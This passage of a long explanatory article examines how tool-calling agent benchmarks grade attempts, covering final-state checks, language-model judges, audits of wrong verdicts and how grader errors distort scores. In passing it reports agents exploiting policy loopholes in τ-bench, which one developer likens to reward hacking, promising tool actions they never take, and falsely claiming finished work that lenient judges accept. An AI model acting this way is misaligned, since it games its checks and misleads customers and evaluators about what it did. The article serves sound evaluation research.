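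In the announcement, Anthropic calls the solution legitimate and presents it as creative problem solving, but concedes that in other contexts a clever way around a constraint could count as reward hacking, where a model games its rules or objectives. Anthropic is more critical in the model's system card, a longer technical document, where it describes the behavior as exploiting a loophole, against the apparent intent of the policy. In some versions, the model also considered moving the customer back to the cheaper cabin afterwards. He would then have a basic economy ticket with changed flights, which the rule is supposed to prevent.

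The system card describes a second route that Anthropic also counts as a loophole. The model cancelled a basic economy booking and made a new one for the desired dates, reasoning that this wasn't a modification. Yet Yao and colleagues introduce τ-bench with an airline example in which the agent should refuse to change a basic economy flight and propose cancelling and rebooking instead. Whether this is a loophole or good service depends on the ticket's cancellation rules, and a score based on only one final state can't show the difference.

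In a follow-up test, Anthropic reworded the policy to make clear that it ruled out every path to a modification, and the model stopped using the loopholes. This is the best evidence that the original wording was at fault. With that wording, the task mainly measured whether a model read an ambiguous policy the way its author did.

Anthropic also corrected the airline tasks and tested three of its models on both versions:

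| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

A footnote elsewhere in the system card gives 67.9% for Opus 4.5 on the original tasks. With either figure, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 score almost the same on the original tasks, but they differ by about ten points on the corrected ones. The loopholes can't account for all of the increase, because the corrections also covered other errors in the setup and grading. Another caveat is that the company was correcting a test of its own models, although it submitted the changes to the benchmark's makers. The company recommends against using the original airline tasks to compare models or to measure how well they follow policies.

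Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since revised the airline, retail and telecom tasks, using an audit by Amazon and contributions from others, including Anthropic. Some revisions replace incorrect expected actions, so scores from before the changes are not comparable with later ones.

Agent-Diff's method would still have given Claude Opus 4.5 a zero. When the expected outcome is a refusal, there are no changes to assert, and under the closed-world rule any change scores zero. The conditions can leave details of an expected change open, but every assertion must hold, so they cannot express "either refuse, or upgrade the ticket and then change the flights". If a task has two acceptable outcomes, someone has to write down both or tighten the policy until only one is acceptable.

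Cao and colleagues found the same problem in their airline transcripts. Some tasks come with written criteria for a good attempt as well as the database comparison. In a few cases, the agent took a legitimate route that the task's author hadn't considered, and the attempt met the written criteria but failed the database comparison.

### Tasks where nothing should change

Claude Opus 4.5 failed because it acted when the expected outcome was to leave the database unchanged. An agent can also pass this kind of task for the wrong reason. These tasks test whether an agent refuses a request that the policy forbids, so the correct final database is the same as the starting one. An agent that reads the policy correctly and refuses will pass, but so will one that misunderstands the request, gives up after an error, refuses everyone or does nothing at all, unless the task also requires a fact in the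 replies.

Cao and colleagues found that some attempts passed purely by accident. The simulated user ends a conversation by writing a special marker. Occasionally it put the marker in the same message as its confirmation ("yes, go ahead"), so the conversation stopped before the agent could act. Such an attempt can pass only if the confirmed action was not part of the expected outcome, which means the agent had offered to do something it shouldn't have done and passed only because the conversation ended early.

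They also describe a recurring pattern in GPT-5's flagged passes. The customer confirmed an action, and the agent promised to carry it out but never made the tool call. If the correct outcome was to leave the database unchanged, this counts as a success, although the customer now believes her booking has changed.

Agent-Diff largely avoids idle passes because its requests are designed to change the data when completed, but it therefore hardly tests whether an agent can refuse. A benchmark could keep the refusals and make them harder to pass by accident. The customer could also ask a question, such as what she paid for the ticket, so that the agent has to look up the booking and report the figure. Or the benchmark could pair each refusal with a task in which a second customer makes the same request with a ticket that allows it. An agent that refuses everyone would pass only the first task.

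## Grading with a language model

A final-state check needs a database that the benchmark controls and a known correct state to compare it with, and many everyday requests have neither. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize today's news and save the summary as a PDF. Tomorrow's news will be different, so nobody can write the correct summary in advance. The agent can choose among several search engines and news services, so there is no single expected series of calls. A program can check that the PDF exists, but not that it summarizes the news fairly.

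A language-model judge can read the summary and assess whether it does what the user asked. ToolAlpaca used GPT-4 as a judge in 2023, and several benchmarks built on MCP servers have since used judges too. Using a judge also saves a lot of programming. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) cites AppWorld, a benchmark with a programmed world of apps, as an example of the work required without one. AppWorld took about 100,000 lines of code and 1,800 automated tests, written over 14 months.

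The main argument against model judges is that their verdicts are also model outputs. A judge can misread a long record, accept an agent's false report of success, or grade more strictly than another judge. Benchmark designers try to limit these problems by giving the judge something specific to check.

### LiveMCPBench: key points and a record of the calls

*LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains everyday tasks and 70 MCP servers with 527 tools, some of which fetch live news, prices or weather. Computer science students proposed 300 tasks and completed them with the tools, writing down key points as they worked. Key points are the steps a successful attempt has to include or the conditions it has to meet. Other students checked the tasks and kept 95.

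One task is to produce a PDF report on current trends in WeChat Reading, an e-book service, including a word cloud. Grading works like this:

1. The judge, DeepSeek-V3 by default, receives the task, the key points, the agent's final response, the record of its tool calls and the descriptions of the tools.
2. Its instructions are to check each key point and to make sure that the information came from a tool call. If the agent answered from memory, the attempt fails.
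3. The judge writes out its reasoning and ends with "success" or "failure". The benchmark score is the share of successes.

A model can also write the key points, so adding tasks takes less human work. For the WeChat report, DeepSeek-V3 mostly restated the request: make a PDF, give it the right title, save it in the right folder, summarize the trends, include a word cloud. The human annotator listed the steps they took, which included creating a Word document, filling it in and converting it to PDF. An agent that writes the PDF directly can do everything the user asked and still miss some of the human key points. This may partly explain why most of the judges Mo and colleagues tried agreed with people more often when they used model-written key points. As a judge, DeepSeek-V3 itself did better with the human ones.

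DeepSeek-V3 agreed with human annotators on 81% of Claude Sonnet 4's attempts. The published figures imply that the annotators passed 67 of the 95 attempts, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with them 71% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 passed 75, and in 13 of its 18 disagreements with the annotators, it passed an attempt that they rejected. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with the annotators on only 59% of attempts. A vote among ten models reached 78%, which was lower than the best single judge.

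Across two Claude models, 45% of the disagreements were cases in which the agent wrongly assumed it had finished, or had information it lacked, and the judge accepted the error. In one case, the agent created the required file without obtaining the information that belonged in it. The judge had the full record of calls but passed the attempt because the file existed. Mo and colleagues put the share of verdicts spoiled by invented tool calls or results at 1.6%, but this must be a narrower category, because the 45% of disagreements amounts to more than 9% of all verdicts.

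The judge also relies on the record of calls, and Mo and colleagues acknowledge that they do not check the final effect on the environment. If a tool reports that it has saved a PDF but the PDF is blank, the record will not show the error.

LiveMCPBench also graded every attempt with a different judge, Qwen2.5-72B. The order of the twelve models hardly changed, but some of the scores did. GPT-4.1's score fell from 39% to 27%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell by only one point. A LiveMCPBench score is therefore more useful for ranking models under the same judge than for estimating how often an agent would succeed.

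### MCP-Atlas: a fixed list of claims

An ordinary program can do some of the grading. *MCP-BENCH* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to measure how many of an agent's calls name an existing tool, fit its schema and run without an error. A language model judge then scores task completion, tool choice and planning. The benchmark shuffles the judge's prompt and averages several scores to make the result more stable. The program's checks are reliable but shallow, because a refund for the wrong order would pass all three.

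In *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues (2026) have the judge decide only whether the agent's final answer contains certain facts. They worry that a judge scoring a whole attempt may treat a long answer differently from a short, correct one.

MCP-Atlas, from the data company Scale AI, has 1,000 tasks, half of them public. It uses 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools. Most tasks need three to six calls, usually to more than one server. The agent gets 10 to 25 tools per task, including some distractors. Every task has a list of claims, based on what the tools return, that a correct answer must contain. People wrote the tasks so that the correct answers would not change over time, which excludes requests like the news summary.

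In one task, the user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman on controls for online advertising. She also wants to know when her company's advertising campaign with the highest engagement rate started, and its locality. The abstract is on arXiv, a site for research papers, and the campaign data is in a Notion database. Three campaigns turn out to be tied. Scale publishes the scores of two real answers to this task. The last column adds an invented answer that leaves out the localities:

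| Claim | GLM 4.5 | GPT-5 | Localities missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's title | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Its abstract | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three campaigns tie at 15% engagement | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Their starting dates | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Their localities | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coverage | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Verdict | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores each claim separately as 1, 0.5 or 0. It receives the user's request, the claim, a scoring guide and the agent's final answer, but not the tool calls. Coverage is the average score across all claims, and an attempt passes if its coverage is at least 0.75.

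Grading with a language model avoids two weaknesses of stricter graders. It accepts a correct answer reached by any route and in any wording. It also gives partial credit, which separates GLM 4.5, which found the paper but looked for the campaigns in the wrong place, from a model that found nothing.

But the average treats all claims as equally important and ignores how they depend on each other. GLM 4.5 earned two of its five points with a single successful search, because finding the paper provides both the title and the abstract. The invented answer passes even though the user explicitly asked for the localities. The average also doesn't penalize false statements that contradict none of the claims. An answer could meet all five claims, add an invented figure for the company's worst campaign, and still have a coverage of 1.0.

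MCP-Atlas's judge also can't tell whether the agent looked anything up. The paper requires tasks that a model can't solve from memory, and no model could guess the contents of the Notion database. But the typical task Scale describes is comparing the share prices at which Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Google went public, which are well-known facts that a model may remember. An agent that answered correctly from memory would pass MCP-Atlas but fail under LiveMCPBench's grading instructions.

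### A refund that never happened

The most serious gap appears when a task requires an action. Suppose someone added the broken kettle to MCP-Atlas, with these claims:

1. The customer's kettle is order A-17.
2. The shop has refunded order A-17.
3. The money will go back to the original payment method.

The agent calls `find_orders`, sees that the kettle is order A-17 and writes: "I'm sorry your kettle arrived broken. I've refunded order A-17, and the money will go back to your original payment method." It never calls `refund_order`. The detail about the payment method comes from the tool's description.

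For each claim, the judge receives the request and this answer. The answer contains all three statements, so a judge that follows its instructions scores each claim 1 and the attempt passes with full coverage, even though the customer gets nothing. A final-state check would fail the attempt because A-17 is still marked as delivered. LiveMCPBench's judge would also have the record of calls, which doesn't include `refund_order`, but it might overlook the omission.

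MCP-Atlas avoids the problem by leaving out every task that would create, send or change anything. Bandi and colleagues say this protects the data on live services, but it also removes the tasks for which their scoring is weakest. A high score is evidence that an agent can find and combine information, but little evidence that it can be trusted to make a refund.

### What the MCP-Atlas scores depend on

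Three people rated the claims for a random sample of 100 tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings matched the majority rating 78% of the time. Bandi and colleagues take this as support for the automated scoring. That rate seems low for claims they describe as having an unambiguous ground truth, although a difference between scores of 0.5 and 1 on one claim often won't change whether the task passes. Vaghasiya and colleagues have since audited final verdicts from both MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench.

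Pass rates also depend on the pass threshold. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in the original paper, passed 62.3% of the tasks at the standard threshold of 0.75, 71.4% at 0.65 and 53.8% at 0.85. The ranking of the models stayed nearly the same across these thresholds.

In April 2026, Scale changed the judging, added retries for temporary tool errors and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 tool calls. It then rescored every model on its leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 62.3% to 69.8%, Gemini 3 Pro from 54.1% to 70.3%, and o3-pro only from 43.6% to 44.5%. Because Scale made the changes together, we can't tell from these scores how much of the difference came from the judge. Scale still names Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, so it may have changed the prompt or the scoring guide instead.

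In late October 2026, the leaders were Muse Spark 1.1 with 88.1%, Claude Fable 5.1 with 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 with 85.8%. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so their order is uncertain. Because so few failures remain, mistakes by the judge or in the claims could account for a substantial share of them.

### Inferring the final state

Chuang and colleagues at PayPal developed proxy state-based evaluation, presented at ACL 2026, to check final states without building a database. A language model reads the conversation and infers what a database would contain.

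A person first writes a scenario. For the kettle, it would contain the customer's goal, her email address, the two delivered orders, the expected final state (A-17 refunded, A-18 unchanged) and what the agent should tell her. An attempt then proceeds as follows:

1. A simulated user makes the request, and the agent replies to her or calls a tool.
2. Another language model plays the tool. It writes a response based on the scenario and the current inferred state.
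3. After each call, a third model, the state tracker, rereads everything so far and writes down the new state. A lookup changes nothing. A refund changes the state only if the tool's response reports success.
4. At the end, a judge compares the last inferred state and the agent's messages with the scenario. It decides whether the agent reached the goal and, if not, whether the agent or the simulated user was at fault. A separate judge looks for facts that the simulated user or tool made up.

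This would normally catch the refund that never happened, because there is no successful tool response from which to infer one. But the inferred state, unlike a database, is not a separate record of what happened. If the simulated tool approves a refund that the real shop would reject, the tracker will record it and the judge may pass it. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge this, and use "verifiable" to mean that people can inspect the evaluation and trace it to explicit conditions, not that a program has confirmed the result.

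They tested the method with 208 scenarios, 51 of which they reserved for evaluation, and report that the judges agree with people more than 90% of the time. Two experts labeled 50 conversations. According to the table of results, both experts and the judge gave the same label 94.7% of the time for made-up tool responses, 94.7% for made-up user statements and 82.7% for whether the agent reached the goal. The average of the three is 90.7%, which may be the source of the reported figure, but an agent's score depends only on whether it reached the goal, where agreement was 82.7%.

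Three-way agreement is a strict measure, because a case counts against the judge even when the two experts disagree. The percentages can't be shares of 50 conversations, since 41 would be 82% and 42 would be 84%. The calculation must therefore differ from the description.

The tracker did better. Three annotators checked 50 of its intermediate states and judged 92% correct. It rereads the whole conversation after each call, so a mistake doesn't automatically carry over into the next state.

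Changing the judge again changed the scores but not the ranking of the five models tested. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, GPT-5's completion rate fell from 85.8% to 75.8% and that of a small Qwen model from 65.6% to 53.8%. The ranking may be good enough for a company that wants to compare agents before its tools are finished. The completion rates are weaker evidence of how many real requests an agent would complete.

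### Do judges check a value or compare it?

All three designs give the judge a reference, such as a key point, a claim or an expected state. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how judges use a reference. They had seven judges decide whether individual arguments in tool calls were correct. Two, CLM and Jev, are scoring models that return a probability instead of text. The other five are language models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 4 to 27 billion parameters.

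A correct argument doesn't always appear in the text that the judge receives. It may have been in an earlier tool response that someone shortened to save space, or it may be a default value that the user never mentioned. To compare judges fairly, Ma and colleagues set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of all correct arguments. They then measured

gap = acceptance of correct values in view − acceptance of correct values of another kind.

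A value is "in view" if it appears in the part of the dialogue that the judge receives. The table gives the range across the seven judges:

| Dataset | Contents | Kind of value | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC-RewardBench | 630 single requests, each with a correct and a wrong call | Defaults from the tool's description | 14.4–50.5 |
| ComplexFuncBench | 347 correct and 644 wrong calls from multi-step tasks | Values cut from the judge's input | 56.0–80.5 |
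| FinTrace | 2,334 correct financial calls and 2,334 altered ones | Values with no matching text anywhere | 23.3–32.5 |

Missing information explains much of the gap on ComplexFuncBench, and judges may have had good reason to be cautious on FinTrace, where only 45% of the values without matching text were correct. Neither explanation applies to FC-RewardBench, because the judges received every default in full and defaults were correct about as often as values in view.

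Two further experiments, with four of the judges, support the idea that judges mainly compare. In one, Ma and colleagues moved the correct value past the point where the judge's input was cut off and left a wrong value in view. The chance that a judge scored a correct value above a wrong one, where 50% is guessing, fell from at least 92% to between 40% and 49%. When three of the judges received the full text, it rose to at least 98%, so they could find the value when it was available.

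The other experiment more closely resembles a benchmark with a mistake in its answer key. Ma and colleagues gave the judges a written reference naming the correct value, then replaced only that value with a wrong one. On FC-RewardBench and ComplexFuncBench, the judges' acceptance rate fell by 15 to 57 percentage points for correct values and rose by 20 to 58 for wrong ones. The effect on wrong values was smaller on FinTrace, whose errors were artificial and perhaps easier to recognize.

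None of the judges was a frontier model, and the study covers single arguments rather than final answers, so its numbers don't apply directly to Gemini 2.5 Pro on MCP-Atlas. The MCP-Atlas judge is also supposed to follow the reference, as long as the claims in it are right. But if a claim gives the wrong starting date for a campaign, there is little reason to expect the judge to give credit to an agent that found the right one.

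Ma and colleagues' remedy is to have a separate model read the full history and write down the expected value before it sees the agent's proposal. This improved all four judges on all three datasets. A version of the model that had already read the proposal endorsed wrong values up to six times as often.

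## How often graders are wrong

A grader produces a false negative when it fails an attempt that succeeded, and a false positive when it passes one that failed. To find out how often each error occurs, someone has to read the trajectories, judge whether each attempt succeeded, and compare those judgments with the grader's results.

### An audit of four benchmarks

Vaghasiya and colleagues published an audit of benchmark verdicts in June 2026. They ran one agent on each of four benchmarks, and three experts reviewed the 496 trajectories. The experts disagreed with 92 of the verdicts, or 18.5%.

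| Benchmark | Basis of the verdict | Agent | Attempts | Disputed verdicts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail | Final database and required statements | Kimi-K2.6 | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | Judge, with a list of claims | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Calls and state of the programmed tools | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Judge, with key points | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

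Replacing the judge with a program doesn't guarantee fewer errors, since BFCL's error rate is higher than MCP-Atlas's. The samples are small, and each rate has a margin of error of five to nine percentage points. The audit therefore doesn't establish that τ²-bench's grader is better than MCP-Atlas's, but the difference between τ²-bench and LiveMCPBench is too large to be chance.

Vaghasiya and colleagues looked more closely at 50 multi-turn BFCL tasks, 25 of which the agent had officially failed. In five of these the agent returned an empty response, and in the other 20 the state of the tools differed from the reference. Some of those 20 were real failures, in which the agent had left out a required action. In others, the difference was a punctuation mark or a field unrelated to the request, or BFCL had ended the attempt before the agent could correct an earlier mistake.

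They break the errors down by direction only for τ²-bench, which had eight false negatives and three false positives. These partly cancel out, so if the experts were right every time, the agent's reported score was too low by five tasks out of 112, about 4.5 points, even though almost 10% of the verdicts were wrong.

### Two disputed verdicts

In one τ²-bench task, a customer wants to cancel two flight reservations and asks for the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, so the agent answered $708. It also made all five expected tool calls and left the database in the expected state. The attempt failed because the grader searched the agent's messages for "1628", a total that included flights the customer was cancelling.

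The false positive that Vaghasiya and colleagues describe is less clear-cut. A customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the conversation to a human without making either return. The attempt passed because the database was unchanged, but a final-state check accepts that only if the answer key contains no returns. Either the key is wrong, or the task's author thought the agent shouldn't make the returns, in which case the transfer may have been correct. The experts judged whether the agent had achieved the user's objective, which is a poor standard for a benchmark that sometimes requires the agent to refuse.

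The $708 example concerns flights, but the audit lists only the retail domain of τ²-bench. The airline domain has 50 tasks, so the 112 attempts can't all have come from it, and the example may belong to a separate run. Vaghasiya and colleagues promised to release the annotated trajectories, which should show where the example came from.

There are other reasons to treat the rates as rough. The audit used only one agent per benchmark, so the rates reflect that agent's habits as well as the grader's weaknesses. An agent that often claims to have finished when it hasn't will expose different errors from one that solves tasks in unusual ways. The review also took 89 hours of the experts' time, or about 11 minutes per trajectory. If all three experts read every trajectory, each spent less than four minutes on it on average. They resolved their disagreements afterwards, but the paper doesn't report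 how many there were.

### The same setup, 23 times

Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same setup. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, a difference of 18 tasks out of 95. The average was 69.4% and the standard deviation was 5.4 points.

The standard deviation is more useful than the range, because the range tends to grow as you add runs. With this standard deviation, two runs of the same agent would differ by more than 7.6 points about a third of the time. A five-point gap between single runs of two agents is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

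For comparison, suppose a weighted coin with a 69.4% chance of success decided each of the 95 tasks. The standard deviation would be

√(0.694 × 0.306 / 95) ≈ 4.7 points.

The real benchmark varied at least this much. One would expect it to vary less, because an agent should almost always pass some tasks and almost always fail others.

These were complete reruns, so the judge doesn't account for all of the variation. The agent may have worked differently each time. The scorer also used a language model to write new key points for every task in every run, and used the human-written ones only if that step failed. The default judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model than the benchmark's creators recommend. Measuring how much of the variation comes from the judge would require scoring one fixed set of trajectories repeatedly.

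Nor is 30.5% a fixed property of LiveMCPBench, since DeepSeek-V3 disagreed with people on only 19% of Claude Sonnet 4's attempts.

### Tool-Veritas

The researchers who conducted the audit recommend their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas. It runs its tools in a sandbox and uses programs to check facts about the sandbox after each turn, such as whether a file exists or a calendar contains an event. A language-model judge assesses only what these checks can't cover, such as whether the agent explained its actions adequately, and it can't overturn a failed check. If a tool call returns an error, the agent gets a limited chance to correct it, and the benchmark separately counts successes that needed a correction.

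Vaghasiya and colleagues tested six models on 70 tasks. Tool-Veritas's grades matched expert judgments on 401 of the 420 attempts (95.5%). It marked the other 19 as failed, though experts considered them successful.

This is encouraging evidence for the design, but it isn't fair to compare it with the 80% agreement on BFCL or the 69% on LiveMCPBench. Vaghasiya and colleagues say that they don't regard the figures as a controlled comparison of benchmarks. The tasks and most of the models were different, and Tool-Veritas's designers could choose tasks whose results are easy to check. It has no task like writing a fair summary of today's news. A better test would be to write checks of this kind for a random sample of τ²-bench or LiveMCPBench tasks and have new annotators review the verdicts.

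### The agent that does nothing

A year before this audit, Zhu and colleagues introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. It covers whether success requires the tested ability (task validity), whether the verdict is right (outcome validity), and what a benchmark should disclose about its weaknesses (reporting). They applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks, most of which test skills other than tool calling. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten in reporting.

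τ-bench was among them. Zhu and colleagues tested it with an agent that returned only empty responses, and this agent passed 38% of the airline tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

The passes came from requests the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. If the answer key for such a task contains no write actions and no facts to mention, an empty response meets both of τ-bench's conditions. Zhu and colleagues treat this mainly as a failure of task validity, because the final database is correct but the agent hasn't shown that it understands the rules.

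An empty response passes 19 of the 50 tasks, or 38%. An agent that scores 60% passes 30 tasks, but these could include all 19 of those. It might have completed only 11 of the 31 tasks that require some action or information. Reporting separate scores for the two groups would make the result much easier to interpret.

Running an empty agent before releasing a benchmark takes little effort and would have revealed the problem. The checklist also recommends writing an automatic solver to prove that every task can be completed, and looking closely at easy tasks that every agent fails. The solver is good at finding broken tools and impossible requests, but it is less useful for finding a wrong answer key if it replays that key, because it would report the key's $1,628 and pass.

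### What happened when people corrected τ-bench

The do-nothing agent makes scores look too high, but τ-bench also had many errors that made them too low. *SABER*, a paper from Amazon, reviewed every airline and retail task and estimated that inconsistencies in the data limited scores to roughly 70% for airline and 92% for retail. One retail answer key exchanged an item for the identical item, although the policy requires a different option. One airline key gave a customer a $150 certificate for a delay, although the policy allows this only if the customer changes or cancels the reservation.

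They also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked details such as which of two credit cards the customer wants to use.

Their corrected version, τ-Bench Verified, fixes the keys and extends the instructions. Some tasks now have several acceptable series of actions. In one booking, for example, the agent passes if it includes either no checked bags or three free ones. The table shows the average of three runs on each version, without the safeguard that *SABER* proposes for agents.

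| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 went from last place to first on the airline tasks after corrections. The original scores were only six points apart, or three tasks, so their order would have meant little even if the answer keys had been correct. On the corrected tasks, GPT-5 and Qwen3 are 20 points apart. Some of the increase probably comes from clearer instructions, which make the tasks easier to complete as well as fairer to grade.

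In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report many of the same errors, and they learned of the Amazon review only after completing their own. They judged 25 of the 50 airline tasks to be flawed. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or grading. Removing these tasks raised the 13 tested agents' average pass^5, the chance of succeeding in all five attempts, from 20.8% to 40.0%.

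These averages imply that pass^5 on the 25 excluded tasks was about 1.6%. Either broken or very difficult tasks would produce such a low score. Kirgis and colleagues began by looking for tasks that hardly any agent passed, which could bias the selection towards difficult tasks. They reduced this risk by also looking for tasks on which stronger agents did worse than weaker ones, and by checking each task by hand.

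The two reviews agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, rejecting 20 and accepting 21. They disagreed on the other nine. Each review found about half the tasks flawed, but which tasks count as flawed depends partly on the reviewer's judgment.

Princeton publishes leaderboards for both the full set and a set of 26 tasks without known problems. The best score is 58.8% on the full set and 83.1% on the 26 tasks. The gap between the best and worst of the 13 agents also grows, from 37.5 to 51 points, as expected after removing tasks that nearly every agent fails.

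According to Barres, one of the creators of τ²-bench, Sierra released τ³-bench on 18 March 2026 with corrections to existing tasks. EvalScope's *tau3 bench* page reports more than 75 fixes in the airline, retail and banking domains. Sierra's announcement has no before-and-after scores for the corrected tasks, so the figures from *SABER* and Anthropic's own test of corrected airline tasks remain the best indication of how such corrections affect scores.

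The do-nothing agent can still pass tasks after an answer key is corrected, and the correction can even help it. In *SABER*'s version of the delay task, the agent should not issue the certificate, so the correct final database matches the starting one. An empty response, which fails the original task, therefore passes the corrected one unless the agent also has to mention some fact.

### Letting language models look for the errors

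Reviewing tasks by hand takes too long for most benchmarks, so researchers have started using language models to do it. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect the instructions, files and grading code of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged at least one major problem in 25.7% of the tasks. A major problem is one that even an expert couldn't overcome with the information in the prompt, such as a missing requirement or a test that rejects correct solutions.

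The model flagged major problems in 44 of the 108 tasks in Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks, but in none of the 114 telecom tasks in τ²-bench. Sierra had revised the telecom tasks two months earlier, which may explain why none were flagged. The test for a major problem may also be too strict for Toolathlon. It depends on whether experienced developers could find the solution from the prompt alone, but an agent with tools can often look up what the prompt leaves out.

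Wang and colleagues checked a sample of 56 major findings by hand and fully confirmed 73% of them, or 91% counting partial matches. To estimate how many problems the method misses, they compared findings from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had proposed independently. The model had found 14 of the 21 problems those repairs addressed. The overall 25.7% therefore includes some false alarms and leaves out some real errors. It also isn't an estimate of how many verdicts are wrong, because a flawed task may still produce the right verdict for most agents.

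Kirgis and colleagues measured the same weakness on the τ-bench airline tasks. They gave two models the policy, the answer key and failed attempts, and compared the results with their own review:

| Reviewer | Tasks reported as flawed | Also flawed in the manual review | Flawed tasks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 1 |

The models missed very few faulty tasks but also flagged sound ones, so they are useful for choosing which tasks a person should read. Deleting every task GPT-5 flagged would have removed a dozen that were judged sound in the manual review, and deleting every task Claude flagged would have removed nine.

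The software that runs an audit can also have bugs. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe five kinds from their own work on safety benchmarks. They made small changes to questions, such as relabelling the answer options, to test whether models' scores stayed stable. On two benchmarks, one of these changes never reached the model, because the program wrote it to a field that the scoring code didn't read. The benchmarks would have appeared perfectly stable because the change couldn't affect the scores.

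Their fix introduced another bug. The new scoring code retrieved probabilities only for the most likely next words and missed the answers it was supposed to compare, so the differences again came out as exactly zero. They found the error only by inspecting the raw probabilities. The case study covered only two models and no tool-calling benchmarks, so it doesn't show how common such bugs are. But it is a good reason to test an audit on a few tasks with known errors before trusting its totals.

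### From wrong verdicts to a wrong score

Suppose an agent truly succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts. The grader fails 10% of the successful attempts and passes 5% of the failed ones:

| | Graded as a pass | Graded as a failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Failed | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Total | 73 | 27 | 100 |

The reported score is 73%. Nine verdicts are wrong, but the score is off by only seven points because one false positive cancels out one false negative. In general, if s is the true success rate, a the share of successes that the grader fails and b the share of failures that it passes,

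reported score = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b = b + s(1 − a − b).

With a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, the measured score is 0.05 + 0.85s. An agent that solves every task would score 90%, and one that solves none would score 5%. A true difference of ten points between two agents would shrink to 8.5.

Grading errors matter more as agents improve, because they make up a larger share of the reported failures. In the table, eight of the 27 reported failures, or 30%, were really successes. If the agent's true success rate rose to 95%, the grader would report about 86%, and two thirds of the reported failures would be grading errors. A developer who reads failed trajectories to find out what the agent can't do would then mostly be reading tasks it had completed correctly.

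If a and b are known, the formula can be reversed:

s = (reported score − b) / (1 − a − b) = (0.73 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.80.

Graders' error rates are rarely known. Estimating them requires manually reviewing both passes and failures, and the rates for one agent may not hold for another.

### When the ranking changes

If a and b are the same for every agent and add up to less than 1, an agent with a higher true success rate always has a higher expected score. The errors don't favor any agent, but they narrow the gaps between expected scores, so chance is more likely to reverse a close result.

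Grader errors can change how two agents rank if the error rates differ between them. Suppose a second agent truly succeeds in only 76% of attempts, fewer than the agent above, but its methods are closer to what the task writers expected. If the grader fails 3% of the second agent's successes and still passes 5% of its failures, that agent scores 0.76 × 0.97 + 0.24 × 0.05, or about 74.9%, which is higher than the better agent's 73%.

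Such differences are likely. A capable agent may find a legitimate solution that isn't in the answer key. A lenient judge may more often pass an agent that confidently reports unfinished work as complete. An agent that gives up easily will do well on tasks where nothing should change.

The results for Tool-Veritas contain a real example, even though its graders agreed with the experts 95.5% of the time. These are the numbers of tasks, out of 70, that each model passed:

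| Model | According to Tool-Veritas | According to the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 66 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 62 | 66 |
| GLM-5 | 62 | 64 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 61 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 41 |

Tool-Veritas scores Claude Sonnet 4.6 eight tasks ahead of GPT-4o-mini. The experts scored it only two tasks ahead, and tied with MiniMax-M3. Most of the differences among the top five models therefore come from the grader. Llama-3.1-8B is last by more than 20 tasks by both counts.

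If 10% of a leaderboard's verdicts on each of two agents are wrong, each score can be off by at most ten points and the gap between them by at most 20, so an agent leading by 25 points would be ahead even in the worst case. That case is unlikely, because every error would have to lower one agent's score or raise the other's, and many errors come from faulty tasks that affect both agents alike. But a three-point lead could disappear if the grader were only slightly harsher on one agent's way of working.

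## Tasks that need several dependent steps

Benchmark papers use "multi-step" for at least four things, which make different demands on an agent:

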